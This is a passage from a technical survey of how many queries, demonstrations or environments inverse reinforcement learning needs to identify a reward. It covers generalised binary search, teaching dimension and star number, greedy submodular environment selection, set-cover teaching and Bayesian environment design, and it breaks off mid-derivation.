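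Entropy appears in upper bounds too. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds the expected number of demonstrations by the initial entropy divided by the least information the best available query can provide. This entropy measures uncertainty about which of the robot's possible action choices are good enough, not about the reward itself. The guaranteed information per query is proportional to δ divided by the number of states, so the bound can be very large even when the entropy is moderate.

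### Splitting the candidates evenly

A learner can finish in about log₂ N yes/no answers only if its queries cut the feasible set roughly in half. *Generalised binary search* picks the query that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, then discards the ones that conflict with the answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives two conditions under which this takes at most a constant times log N queries.

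The first condition is that some random mixture of queries makes every candidate predict "yes" about as often as "no". A coherence parameter c\* measures how far the best mixture is from this balance. It is 0 if some mixture balances every candidate's predictions exactly, and close to 1 if every mixture leaves some candidate predicting the same answer almost every time.

The second condition is that a chain of queries connects any two queries, with at most k candidates changing their prediction from one query in the chain to the next.

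To see why these conditions help, suppose that no query splits the remaining candidates well. Because of the balanced mixture, the majority can't predict "yes" on every query or "no" on every query. So there is a query where most candidates predict "yes" and another where most predict "no". Somewhere along the chain between them, the majority has to flip. Since only k candidates change at each link, the majority can flip without passing near an even split only if few candidates are left. Nowak derives the bound

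$$n \le \left\lceil \frac{\log N}{\log(1/\lambda)} \right\rceil, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{\frac{1+c^*}{2},\ \frac{k+1}{k+2}\right\}.$$

In the best case, with c\* = 0 and k = 1, each query removes at least a third of the candidates. A million candidates then take at most 35 queries, compared with the minimum of 20.

Error-free comparisons of trajectories can meet both conditions. A comparison reveals the sign of $r^\top(\eta_1-\eta_2)$, so each candidate reward divides the space of occupancy differences into two halves with a flat boundary. Nowak proves that c\* = 0 and k = 1 for such candidates if the learner can query any point in the space. The running case would then take at most about 11,360 comparisons, 1.7 times the minimum. But a fixed list of environments offers only some occupancy differences, so both conditions can fail. A lab can check them by computer for a sample of candidate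 rewards, though not for all $10^{2000}$.

When answers are noisy, the simplest remedy is to repeat each question and take a majority vote. With 20 questions and a 20% error rate, asking each question 19 times gives 95% confidence in the whole sequence, which takes 380 answers. Nowak's method keeps every candidate but lowers its weight whenever it conflicts with an answer. In the best case above, his theorem guarantees 95% confidence after about 340 answers. The advantage grows with N, because his bound is proportional to log(N/δ), while repetition adds another logarithmic factor. Both methods assume that errors are independent, so neither helps when a person misunderstands a question and gives the same wrong answer every time.

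### Rewards with one hidden exception

Some reward classes have no even splits. Suppose the lab has a default reward that is nearly right, but the operators may want something different in one of 10,000 environments. For example, one building may have a storeroom that robots must not enter. The class has 10,001 candidates (the default and one for each possible exception), so the counting minimum is 14 yes/no answers.

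The lab needs 10,000 queries in the worst case. A demonstration in environment 17, for example, shows whether the exception is there. If it isn't, the lab has eliminated only one of the 10,001 candidates. As long as the lab finds no exception, the default and at least one exception remain possible until it has checked every environment, regardless of the order. Even if the lab knows that there is exactly one exception and that it is equally likely to be in any environment, it needs about 5,000 queries on average.

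Nowak describes the same problem for functions that equal +1 on one of N disjoint intervals and −1 elsewhere. Here c\* is 1 − 2/N, and no method beats checking the intervals one by one. But if the learner may ask whether the right interval lies in a chosen group of intervals, log₂ N questions are enough. Similarly, the lab could ask its operators whether any of the first 5,000 buildings has a forbidden storeroom, provided somebody knows. It could also build an environment where many of the possible exceptions would show up together.

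Even a reward with only two unknown weights can allow that many exceptions. Suppose each environment contains one offer that the demonstrator can accept or decline, and the offer in environment i is worth $w\cdot u_i - c$. Here w holds the two weights, c is a known cost just below 1, and the directions $u_i$ are evenly spaced around the unit circle. If w = 0, the demonstrator declines every offer. If $w = u_i$, the demonstrator accepts offer i and declines all the others.

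With 10,000 environments around the circle, however, each exception is worth at most 0.0000002, so a lab that tolerates some error can ignore it. If only exceptions worth at least 0.01 matter, at most 44 can fit around the circle.

This way of avoiding a full search fails with 1,000 weights. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so 10,000 of them can have every pairwise dot product below 0.25. Setting c = 0.5 makes each exception worth 0.5. A lab with 1,000 weights, an accuracy of 0.01 and 10,000 environments of this kind therefore has to visit all of them in the worst case, which takes 833 hours of operator time.

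### Teaching dimension and star number

The *teaching dimension* is one of two closely related quantities that distinguish classes a learner can halve from classes it has to search one by one. It is the number of examples a teacher who knows the reward needs to rule out all other candidates, in the worst case over the rewards in the class. For thresholds on a line it is 2. In the storeroom example, the teacher needs one example if there is an exception and 10,000 if there isn't, so the teaching dimension is 10,000. Since a learner never needs fewer error-free answers than a teacher, the teaching dimension is a second minimum alongside log N / log K.

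*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) defines the *star number* of a class as the largest s for which there are s queries and s + 1 candidates $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_s$ such that, on those queries, each other $h_i$ differs from $h_0$ only on query i. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals, because an interval can be small enough to contain just one point of any finite set. If every interval on a line of length 1 must have length at least w, the star number is between 2/w and 2/w + 2, rounded down. For w = 0.01, that is about 200.

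Hanneke and Yang prove that if a teacher can use only m given queries, the teaching dimension for the least favourable choice of these m is the smaller of m and the star number s. One step of the proof shows why the star number appears. If a set of examples is a smallest one that singles out $h_0$, removing any example must let another candidate back in, or a smaller set would do. That candidate agrees with $h_0$ on all the other examples in the set and differs on the removed one, so it is one of the exceptions in the definition of the star number.

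Their main theorem for error-free yes/no answers gives the number of queries needed to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, for the least favourable distribution of questions. Up to constant factors, it lies between

$$\max\left\{\min\left(s,\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right),\ V,\ \log\min\left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon},N\right)\right\} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(s,\tfrac{V}{\epsilon}\right)\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon},$$

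where V is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of questions on which the class contains every combination of answers. If s is finite, the number of queries grows only with log(1/ε). If s is infinite, it grows at least as fast as 1/ε, which is hardly better than asking random questions.

Here ε is an average over questions, so hidden exceptions matter less. If all 10,000 environments count equally, a learner can assume the default without asking anything and be wrong in at most one of them. Hidden exceptions require many queries only if the lab cares about its worst environment, or if it may later use the robot mostly in environments it didn't check.

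Computing the exact star number of a realistic reward class is probably impractical, but a lab can look for warning signs. It can sample some candidate rewards, compute the best policy for each in every environment, and count the environments in which each pair's best policies behave differently. If many candidates differ from the same one in only one or two environments, a budget based on log N is too small. Li (2025) proves in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that a related measure, the policy eluder dimension, is finite exactly when the star number and the threshold dimension are both finite.

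### Lower bounds for random data

Counting also gives lower bounds for learners that receive random data instead of choosing queries. The standard tool is Fano's inequality. If all N candidates are equally likely and the data carry I units of information about which one is true, then

$$P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log N}.$$

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) applies this to a learner that knows the optimal policy but has to estimate the transition probabilities from one trajectory of m steps. The paper constructs a family of problems with n states and two actions. The first action is always optimal, and the second has different transition probabilities in each problem. Each problem has a reward that makes the first action optimal in that problem and in no other. To find a suitable reward, the learner therefore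 has to identify which problem generated the trajectory.

The problems also satisfy *β-strict separability*, meaning that some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 makes the optimal action better than any other by at least β in every state.

With n such problems, the learner fails at least half the time unless it sees at least on the order of n log n transitions. For 1,000 states, the formula gives a minimum of about 800 transitions. Telling 1,000 problems apart takes only 10 bits, but these problems are so similar that each transition provides at most about 0.005 bits. In simulations with seven states and seven actions, all five existing methods tested succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the bound.

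In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) proved an upper bound on the order of n² log(nk) for n states and k actions. This leaves a gap of roughly a factor of n between the upper and lower bounds.

The lower bound comes from not knowing the environment rather than from ambiguity in the demonstrator's behaviour. A lab with an exact simulator would know which problem it faced and wouldn't need the trajectory. The bound also relies on very small margins, with β about 0.00002 for 1,000 states. If the optimal action is better by a wider margin, fewer transitions may be enough.

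*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies a learner that tries to match the demonstrator's performance but need not identify the reward. Each demonstration consists of a random context, such as a question, and one response. The learner knows that the true reward is one of N candidate rewards, but not which one, and gets no feedback on its own responses. It returns k responses, the best of which must on average be worth at most ε less than the demonstrator's.

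If the learner may return at least two responses, the number of demonstrations it needs in the worst case is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{\log N}{\log k}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

however good or bad the demonstrator is. With only one response and no assumption about the demonstrator's skill, it is proportional to (log N + log(1/δ))/ε² when N is large enough. For two or more responses, Chakraborty and Ma prove upper and lower bounds that agree up to constants. For one response, they prove a lower bound that matches an earlier upper bound by Joshi and colleagues.

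Chakraborty and Ma explain the difference with a question that has two possible answers, only one of them right. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the demonstrator gives the right answer 52% of the time. A learner allowed one response must find out which answer is slightly more common, which takes about 1,700 demonstrations for 95% confidence. If the learner is allowed two responses, it can return both answers without any demonstrations.

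For a million candidate rewards, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 7,000 demonstrations with two responses and 2,800 with ten. Both are far above 20, mainly because the learner can't choose the contexts. It has to wait about 100 demonstrations, on average, to see a type of question that comes up 1% of the time.

If the demonstrator is always optimal, the number of candidates matters in almost the same way as in the counting argument. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a method that takes questions one at a time and produces $k$ responses to each. With $N$ candidates, it fails to include an optimal answer on at most $\log_{k+1} N$ questions. For a million candidates, that is at most 19 failures with one response per question and 6 with nine.

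A stricter goal is to match the demonstrator under all N rewards at once. Chakraborty and Ma show that for small ε, responses beyond the second then no longer reduce the log N term. Their lower bound for a single response under this goal has an explicit constant, so it can be calculated, but it may help little with budgeting. For a million rewards, ε = 0.001, δ = 0.05 and an arbitrary demonstrator, it shows only that 64 demonstrations are too few.

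These lower bounds hold for some reward classes of size N, whereas the counting bound holds for every class, because identification requires the learner to tell all the candidates apart. Matching the demonstrator may not require distinguishing any of them. If the demonstrator's responses are optimal under every reward in the class, the learner needs no demonstrations, because it can pick the response with the highest total across all N rewards.

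## Choosing environments when the demonstrator makes no errors

Hidden exceptions take many rounds to find when a lab must choose its environments from a fixed list. A lab that can build any environment can test every state in the same round, so it needs very few rounds. Two algorithms do this, and both assume that the demonstrator always acts optimally and reveals a full policy each time.

### Building any environment

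Amin and Singh call a learner with this freedom an *omnipotent experimenter*. It can set any transition probabilities but cannot change the rewards. Their algorithm first finds the demonstrator's best and worst states, then measures all the other states against those two.

The first stage is a knockout tournament to find the best state. The lab pairs up the states and, in each state, lets the demonstrator either stay or move to the other state in the pair. If the demonstrator stays in the kitchen when it could move to the workshop, the kitchen's reward must be at least as high as the workshop's, whatever the discount factor. One environment can hold 500 such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates, and 1,000 states take ten rounds. A second tournament, in which the losers advance, finds the worst state.

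In the second stage, the best and worst states become sinks, which the demonstrator can't leave. In every other state, the demonstrator faces the choice described earlier, between staying forever and taking a gamble on the best and worst states. The lab adjusts the odds of the gamble by binary search. Suppose a state is worth 0.37 on the scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The demonstrator accepts a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state, so the state is worth at most 0.5. It then refuses a 25% chance and accepts a 37.5% chance. After six rounds, the lab knows the value is between 0.359 and 0.375, and the midpoint of that range is within 0.01 of the true value.

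All 998 searches run at the same time, because each state has its own gamble with its own odds. The number of states therefore affects only the length of the tournaments. The algorithm takes O(log(d/ε)) rounds in total for d states, or 10 + 10 + 6 = 26 in the running case.

The lab can save ten of these rounds. After the first round of the first tournament, the best state is among the 500 winners and the worst is among the 500 losers. The two groups share no states, so both tournaments can continue in the same environments, and 16 rounds are enough.

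### Adjusting known rewards

Amin and colleagues need even fewer rounds by keeping the same environment throughout and changing the task reward, the known reward that the demonstrator adds to its own. One state, the reference state, has a reward of 0, and the demonstrator can't leave it. In every other state, the demonstrator can either stay forever or move to the reference state. If it stays in state s when the task reward there is R(s), then θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0. If it leaves, the sum is at most 0.

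Suppose the demonstrator's own reward for being in a storeroom is 0.3, and the lab knows only that it is between −1 and 1. The demonstrator stays when there is no task reward, so its own reward is at least 0. It leaves when the penalty is 0.5 and stays when the penalty is 0.25, so the reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. After seven rounds the range is 0.016 wide, and its midpoint is within 0.008 of the true value.

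The lab can again run all the searches at once, and it doesn't need a tournament because the known rewards already provide a unit of measurement. The number of rounds is O(log(1/ε)) and doesn't depend on the number of states. In the running case, the lab needs 7 rounds if every reward is within 1 of the reference state's. If it knows only that all the rewards are between −1 and 1, it needs an eighth round, because two rewards can differ by as much as 2.

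The method depends on the demonstrator counting the task reward at its stated value. Simulated experts are programmed to do this. A person who is told that standing in the storeroom now earns 0.25 points has to weigh those points against whatever made them avoid the storeroom, and the lab can't tell from their answers whether they weighed them correctly.

### Why seven rounds are enough

Seven rounds may seem to contradict the counting minimum of 6,644 yes/no answers for the running case. But each round returns a yes/no answer for every state except the reference, so seven rounds return 7 × 999 = 6,993 answers. With two actions per state, six rounds would return only 5,994, so no method that relies on two-action policies could finish in six. (The earlier minimum of three full policies was for a robot with five actions.)

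Amin and Singh's 26 rounds could return about 26,000 answers, but the algorithm uses only 7,986 of them. It uses 999 for each of the two tournaments and 5,988 for the gambles. The last round of each tournament, for example, compares just two states and leaves the other 998 unused.

### From policies to trajectories

A lab that watches an operator usually sees a trajectory instead of a full policy, and then the totals look very different.

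In the environment that Amin and colleagues use, each trajectory contains only one informative choice. The demonstrator starts in some state and either stays there or moves to the reference state, where nothing more happens. Learning what the demonstrator would do in all 999 non-reference states therefore takes 999 trajectories per round, or 6,993 over the 7 rounds. Amin and Singh's algorithm also learns only one choice per trajectory, which settles one pair or one gamble.

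| Running case | Amin and Singh | Amin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab changes | transition probabilities | task rewards |
| Full policies | 26 | 7 |
| Trajectories | 7,986 | 6,993 |
| Operator time at five minutes each | 666 hours | 583 hours |

For comparison, one demonstration in each of the lab's 10,000 environments takes 833 hours. So a claim that "seven demonstrations" identify 1,000 parameters could be off by a factor of 1,000, depending on what the lab counts as a demonstration.

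These figures assume that the lab chooses where each trajectory starts. Amin and colleagues draw the starting state at random, which is harmless when each answer covers every state. If the answers are trajectories, the lab would need about 7,500 random starts on average to see all 999 states once, or about 52,000 for seven complete rounds.

However, most of the factor of 1,000 comes from this particular environment. A lab could instead arrange the states in layers of two, so that the demonstrator chooses between the two states in the next layer at every step. Both states in a layer lead to the same choices, so each choice depends only on the rewards of the two states being compared. A trajectory through 20 layers then gives 20 comparisons instead of one. The running case would still need at least 333 of these trajectories by the counting argument, but that is far fewer than 7,000.

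Both algorithms also rely heavily on the demonstrator making no errors, since binary search never returns to a range it has ruled out. Misjudging a close call does little harm. Suppose a state is worth 0.49 and the demonstrator wrongly refuses a 50% gamble. The search then settles just above 0.5, so the error is about as large as the difference the demonstrator misjudged. Random slips can cause larger errors. If a state has a reward of 0.8 and the demonstrator leaves it by accident in the first round, the search confines the estimate to values below 0. At a slip rate of 1%, about 70 of the 6,993 answers would be wrong.

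### Choosing greedily from a given set

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic for a learner to have full control over the demonstrator's environment. Someone who builds mazes can move the walls, but can't make a single step carry the demonstrator from one corner to the opposite one. Amin and Singh therefore also study a *restricted experimenter*, which has to choose from a given set of environments. It can learn no more than it would by trying every environment in the set, so the aim is to learn as much as possible from a few of them.

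They measure progress by the volume of the feasible set. Let f be the volume of all the rewards that the answers so far have ruled out. For each available environment, the learner considers every answer it might get and finds the one that would rule out the least. It then chooses the environment where this worst case is best:

$$E_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{E}\ \min_{R,\,\pi}\ \big[f(\mathcal{E}\cup(E,\pi)) - f(\mathcal{E})\big].$$

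Here $\mathcal{E}$ stands for the environments and answers so far, R is any reward in the feasible set, and π is any policy that is optimal for R in environment E.

"Volume" can also mean the number of candidates in a finite class, or the total probability of the remaining rewards under a prior. If every environment has two possible answers, counting candidates turns the rule into generalised binary search. With 100 candidates left, the learner prefers an environment that splits them 60/40 over one that splits them 95/5.

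This rule is *greedy*, because it looks only one step ahead. That can be a poor strategy in general, but it works reasonably well here because f is *submodular*. Guillory and Bilmes (2010), in *Interactive Submodular Set Cover*, describe submodularity as diminishing returns, meaning that adding an item to a small collection gains at least as much as adding it to a larger collection that contains the small one. Here, an answer can never rule out more candidate rewards by coming later. Suppose an answer would rule out 30 of the 100 candidates if it came first. If other answers have already ruled out 20 of those 30, it rules out only 10 more.

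Let $\text{OPT}_n$ be the largest volume that any strategy can be sure of ruling out with n environments, even if it chooses each one in light of earlier answers. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy rule gets to within ε of $\text{OPT}_n$ after

$$B = n\ln\frac{\text{OPT}_n}{\epsilon} \;\le\; n\ln\frac{V}{\epsilon}$$

environments, where V is the volume of the whole reward class.

To see why, suppose the greedy rule has ruled out less than $\text{OPT}_n$ so far, and call the difference the gap. Suppose also that every environment now returned its least helpful answer. Even with these answers, the best strategy's n environments would together rule out at least $\text{OPT}_n$, which would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, the n answers' individual gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of these environments would close 1/n of the gap by itself, even in its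 worst case. The greedy rule picks an environment whose worst case is at least as good, so each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 1/n. After B steps the gap is at most $\text{OPT}_n e^{-B/n}$, and setting this equal to ε gives the formula.

The imagined answers may contradict one another, meaning that no single reward would produce all of them. The argument still holds, because contradictory answers rule out every reward in the class, which is more than the best strategy can guarantee.

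### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee is useful for finite classes of moderate size. With a million candidates, V is a million, and a gap of less than one candidate must be zero. If some strategy can always identify the reward with 20 environments, the greedy rule needs at most 20 × ln(1,000,000), or about 277.

This bound is nearly useless in the running case. The ε in the formula is a volume, not an error in the parameters. Knowing all 1,000 parameters to within 0.01 means confining them to $10^{-2000}$ of the original volume, and the natural logarithm of $10^{2000}$ is about 4,605. The greedy rule may therefore need about 4,605 environments for every one that the best strategy uses. If the best strategy uses three, the bound is about 13,800, which is more than the 10,000 environments the lab has to try.

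Settling for a larger ε doesn't help much, because volume is a poor measure of uncertainty when there are many parameters. With two parameters, shrinking a square feasible region to 1% of its volume reduces its sides to 10% of their original length. With 1,000 parameters, shrinking a cube by the same factor only reduces its sides to 99.5%. The lab could rule out 99% of the reward class and still know almost nothing about any particular parameter.

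The logarithmic factor is not just a weakness of the proof. Guillory and Bilmes study a more general problem with a finite set of candidates, and prove both a guarantee of the same kind and a hardness result that matches it up to constant factors. Amin and Singh borrow many of their techniques but adapt them, because a continuous reward class contains infinitely many candidates.

The theorem also doesn't show whether the reward can be identified. It only compares the greedy rule with the best strategy on the same set of environments, and that strategy may do badly too. In the storeroom example, every strategy has to visit all 10,000 buildings in the worst case, and no strategy can learn the value of sunshine from a robot that can't affect the weather.

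A lab with a reliable prior may care more about the average number of environments it needs than about the worst case. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), by Golovin and Krause, mainly analyses how greedy rules perform on average. For some problems, its guarantees don't grow with the number of candidates the way Guillory and Bilmes's do. However, they require a condition that depends on the prior as well as the objective, so the lab has to check that the condition holds for the prior it uses.

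Guillory and Bilmes's version is more convenient for a lab that wants good behaviour rather than the exact reward. Their algorithm can work towards a goal that depends on the unknown truth, such as ensuring that every remaining candidate disagrees with the true one on at most κ cases. A lab with 10,000 environments could set κ to 100 and stop once every remaining reward would lead to the right policy in at least 9,900 of them. Guillory and Bilmes show that identifying the truth first and then pursuing the goal can perform much worse than the best strategy. They also allow some queries to count more than others towards the total, which would suit a lab where some environments take longer to set up.

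### Approximating the greedy step

Even when the bound is good enough, a lab can't follow the greedy rule exactly. The rule requires computing the volume of every feasible set that might result from each environment, which Amin and Singh note is impossible without further assumptions about the environments or the rewards.

To estimate the fraction of the feasible set's volume that an answer would rule out, a random walk inside the set, called a hit-and-run sampler, draws 1,000 rewards spread roughly evenly over it. The computer works out what each reward predicts in a handful of candidate environments. The estimate is the fraction of the sampled rewards that the answer would rule out.

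A lab that did this for all 10,000 of its environments would have to solve 10 million planning problems per round, one for each combination of environment and sampled reward. It would probably have to consider only some of its environments each round, which weakens the guarantee. If the lab always picked an environment at least half as good as the best one, the proof would still work with twice as many environments. But a small random selection may not contain any environment that good.

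Sampling can also miss rare rewards. If fewer than one in 1,000 of the remaining rewards predict unusual behaviour in some environment, the sample may well contain none of them. The lab would then see no reason to try that environment, although it might be the only one that could reveal a hidden exception.

### The maze experiment

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on 10 × 10 mazes in which the learner chose where to put the walls. In each simulation, one random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. The discount factor was 0.8. The learner saw the demonstrator's full policy in each maze and had to estimate the rewards of all 100 squares. They measured accuracy by the largest error in any square's estimated reward.

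In most mazes, it is hard to tell that the small rewards are worth a tenth of the large one. Ignoring the other squares, a demonstrator prefers to settle on a small reward only if the large one is at least 11 steps further away, since $0.8^{10}$ (0.107) is more than a tenth and $0.8^{11}$ (0.086) is less. No two squares in an open 10 × 10 grid are more than 18 steps apart, so differences that large are uncommon without long detours, and the main way to create them is to place walls well.

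The experiment compared the greedy rule with two ways of choosing mazes at random. One included each wall with probability 0.5. The other varied the density of walls from row to row and column to column, which produced more diverse mazes. The greedy rule sampled ten of these more diverse mazes in each round and picked the best of the ten. The results are averages over 20 simulations:

| Method | Mazes | Largest error |
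|---|---|---|
| Best single maze and settings | 1 | more than 5 |
| Better of the two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 25 | 0.27 |

An estimate that got the large reward right but missed the small ones entirely would have an error of 1. So after 25 mazes, the random methods had found the large reward but were typically still badly wrong about at least one small one, while the greedy rule had a fair estimate of all six. The greedy rule reached the random methods' final accuracy with about a third fewer mazes. The random methods also appeared to level off. Amin and Singh suggest that these methods had already learned everything they could from typical random mazes.

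The greedy rule achieved this by choosing from only ten mazes at a time, so even a rough approximation can be worthwhile. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable when the experimenter can change only the walls. Distances are whole numbers of steps, so a direct choice between one small reward and the large one can only show that the small one is between 0.86 and 1.07. An omnipotent experimenter could use gambles to narrow this range arbitrarily.

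After each round, the learner picked a single estimate from the feasible set using a formula that favours rewards with many zeros. This helped all the methods, because the true rewards had 94 zeros out of 100. With less sparse rewards, the same feasible sets might have led to much larger errors. The formula has a setting for how strongly to favour zeros, and the results were similar as long as this wasn't too high. Above a certain level, the formula gave every square an estimated reward of zero.

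Amin and Singh also ran the comparison with trajectories. A trajectory shows the demonstrator's choices only in the squares it visits, so many policies are consistent with it. The exact feasible set contains every reward for which at least one of these policies is optimal. This set is awkward to compute, so the greedy rule filled in the missing choices arbitrarily and treated the result as the demonstrator's policy. That may rule out the true reward, because the demonstrator might have chosen differently in the squares it didn't visit.

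### Covering constraints in two stages

*Hierarchical set cover optimal teaching*, a teaching method from Larian and colleagues that doesn't measure volume, starts from a list of every linear inequality on the reward weights that any feedback in any training environment could provide.

In the first stage, the method repeatedly picks the environment that could provide the most uncovered inequalities, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. In the second, it picks individual demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback from those environments in the same way. Both stages are examples of *set cover*, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

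The method extends *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Brown and Niekum use set cover to choose demonstrations in a single environment. They prove that the procedure always stops, because a finite environment has finitely many optimal choices to demonstrate. They also state that it comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the minimum number of demonstrations, but that factor normally describes how much a fixed number of greedy choices can cover. For the number of choices needed to cover everything, Guillory and Bilmes cite the standard guarantee, which is logarithmic. For example, if no environment provides more than 1,000 inequalities, the first stage picks at most about 7.5 times as many environments as necessary.

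Larian and colleagues minimise the number of environments first and the amount of feedback second, which makes sense if setting up an environment is the main expense. In the running example, though, demonstrations are, so the lab would rather use two environments with three demonstrations each than one environment with ten. The method would select the single environment.

The researchers tested the method on 6 × 6 grid worlds with varying layouts and on grids containing lava. The reward in the lava grids had four features: the distance to the goal, standing on lava, standing next to lava, and a small penalty per step. Each kind of grid had 50 environments with the same reward weights. The researchers held out ten of these from teaching and measured regret on them afterward. For comparison, *uniform teaching* gave the same amount of feedback but picked it at random from all the training environments.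 They repeated the experiment ten times with new environments and rewards.

In the plain grid world, the two-stage method had zero regret in the held-out environments with all four types of feedback, while uniform teaching had substantial regret with each. In the lava grids, the two-stage method had almost no regret, while uniform teaching again had some with every type. In the paper's appendix map of all 50 lava environments, the two-stage method had an average regret of 0.188 with emergency stops, compared with zero for the other three types of feedback.

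The average number of environments in use was small:

| Feedback | Grid world, two-stage | Grid world, uniform | Lava, two-stage | Lava, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The numbers of environments the methods use mostly differ by less than one, which can't explain the large differences in regret. With corrections in the lava grids, for example, the two methods used almost the same number of environments, but only uniform teaching left noticeable regret. The teacher's choice of environments and feedback evidently matters more than the number of environments.

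Larian and colleagues conclude that choosing environments strategically is critical. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because uniform teaching picks both the environments and the feedback at random. A fairer test would choose the environments well and the feedback at random, or the other way round. Good feedback in randomly chosen environments might produce much of the improvement.

A lab also can't use these counts to estimate how many environments it would need to learn an unknown reward. The teacher in this experiment knows the true weights, so it can work out the answer to every possible query in advance and give only the informative ones. A learner has to choose queries without knowing which answers will be informative, so it may need far more environments.

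A lab could still use the method to plan. It could draw 100 rewards from its reward class and run the two-stage method on each as if it were the true one. Environments that the method picks for most of these rewards are probably good ones to start with. If the method picks different environments for almost every reward, the lab should expect to need many more environments than the method picks in any single run.

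## Choosing environments when demonstrations are noisy

When demonstrations are noisy, a learner has to judge, usually from single trajectories, how likely each candidate reward is instead of ruling candidates out. Researchers have proposed two main ways to choose environments. One requests a demonstration in the environment where acting on the current reward estimate might do the most harm. The other picks the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour should reveal the most about the reward. Only the second has a bound on the number of demonstrations.

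### Going where the estimate may fail

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a probability distribution over rewards. For a policy π in an environment E, the *Bayesian regret* is the value lost, averaged over this distribution:

$$\mathrm{BR}(E,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,E}-V^{\pi}_{R,E}\big].$$

For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret. It then asks for a demonstration in the *maximin* environment, the one where this lowest regret is highest.

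Suppose the operators are equally likely to value the kitchen at 1 and the workshop at 0, or the other way round. If the robot can reach only the kitchen, going there is optimal in both cases, so the regret is 0. If it can reach either room, it will pick the wrong one half the time, so the regret is 0.5 and the learner asks for a demonstration in that environment. If the valued room were worth 10 instead of 1, the regret would be 5. The rule therefore accounts for the stakes as well as the uncertainty, and doesn't use demonstrations to learn about states that no good policy would visit.

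Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of rewards from the current distribution.
2. In every environment, find the best policy for the average of these rewards. This policy minimises the Bayesian regret, because value is linear in the rewards.
3. Request a demonstration in the environment where that policy loses the most on average.
4. Update the distribution.

If the maximin regret is zero, the average reward leads to an optimal policy in every available environment (Lemma 4.1 of the paper). This is because a loss can't be negative, so an average loss of zero means zero loss under every reward that still has positive probability, and these should include the true one.

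The lemma suggests when to stop, but noisy demonstrations rarely push any reward's probability to exactly zero, so in practice a lab would stop at some small regret. This is a weaker assurance because, if the true reward has a probability of only 1%, an average regret of 0.01 still allows a loss of 1 under that reward. The paper also has no bound on how many rounds it takes to reach a given regret.

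The evidence for the rule is therefore experimental. ED-BIRL, the version for small problems, assumes that the demonstrator chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested it in a maze with three goal squares worth 1 and several lava squares worth −1, where the learner could move obstacles and saw two trajectories per layout. After three layouts, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. With a fixed layout, it found only the nearest goal. With random layouts it also missed goals, and some layouts walled the demonstrator in.

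ED-AIRL, the version for larger problems, represents the reward with a neural network. It has no probability distribution, so it estimates the reward separately from each environment visited so far and looks for the environment where the combined estimate performs worst according to the separate ones. The researchers compared it with picking environments at random and with staying in one environment. They gave each method 50 trajectories, then trained new policies on the learned rewards in ten unseen environments. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

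| Task | ED-AIRL | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments beat using one in nearly every case. The benefit of choosing them is less clear, since ED-AIRL beat random selection on only two of the four tasks, and the differences on the other two are within the margin of error. On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, so learning a reward was hardly necessary for that task.

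The method is also slow. The number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds took half a day to a full day on one machine.

### Curvature as information

Villin and colleagues give a bound for an entropy-regularised demonstrator with a known *inverse temperature* η. This is 1/λ in the earlier notation, so a higher η means fewer mistakes. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with an unknown weight vector θ.

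A two-parameter example illustrates the method. A robot in a hall chooses once whether to stay (worth 0) or enter a room. In nine of the ten available environments the room is the kitchen, worth θ₁. In the tenth it is the workshop, worth θ₂. With η = 1, a demonstrator enters a room worth θ with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the best achievable value, including the entropy term, is $\log(1+e^{\theta})$.

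The second derivative of this value, its curvature, is p(1 − p), and it measures how much one demonstration reveals about θ. If the kitchen is worth 0, the demonstrator enters half the time and the curvature is 0.25. If it is worth 5, the demonstrator enters 99.3% of the time and the curvature is 0.0066. An observer can hardly tell whether the kitchen is worth 5 or 6, because the demonstrator almost always enters in either case. The number of demonstrations needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the curvature.

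With several parameters, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, $\mathcal{H}_E(\theta)$. For any direction v in parameter space, $v^\top\mathcal{H}_E v$ is the information that environment E provides about the reward in that direction. In the nine kitchen environments the matrix is

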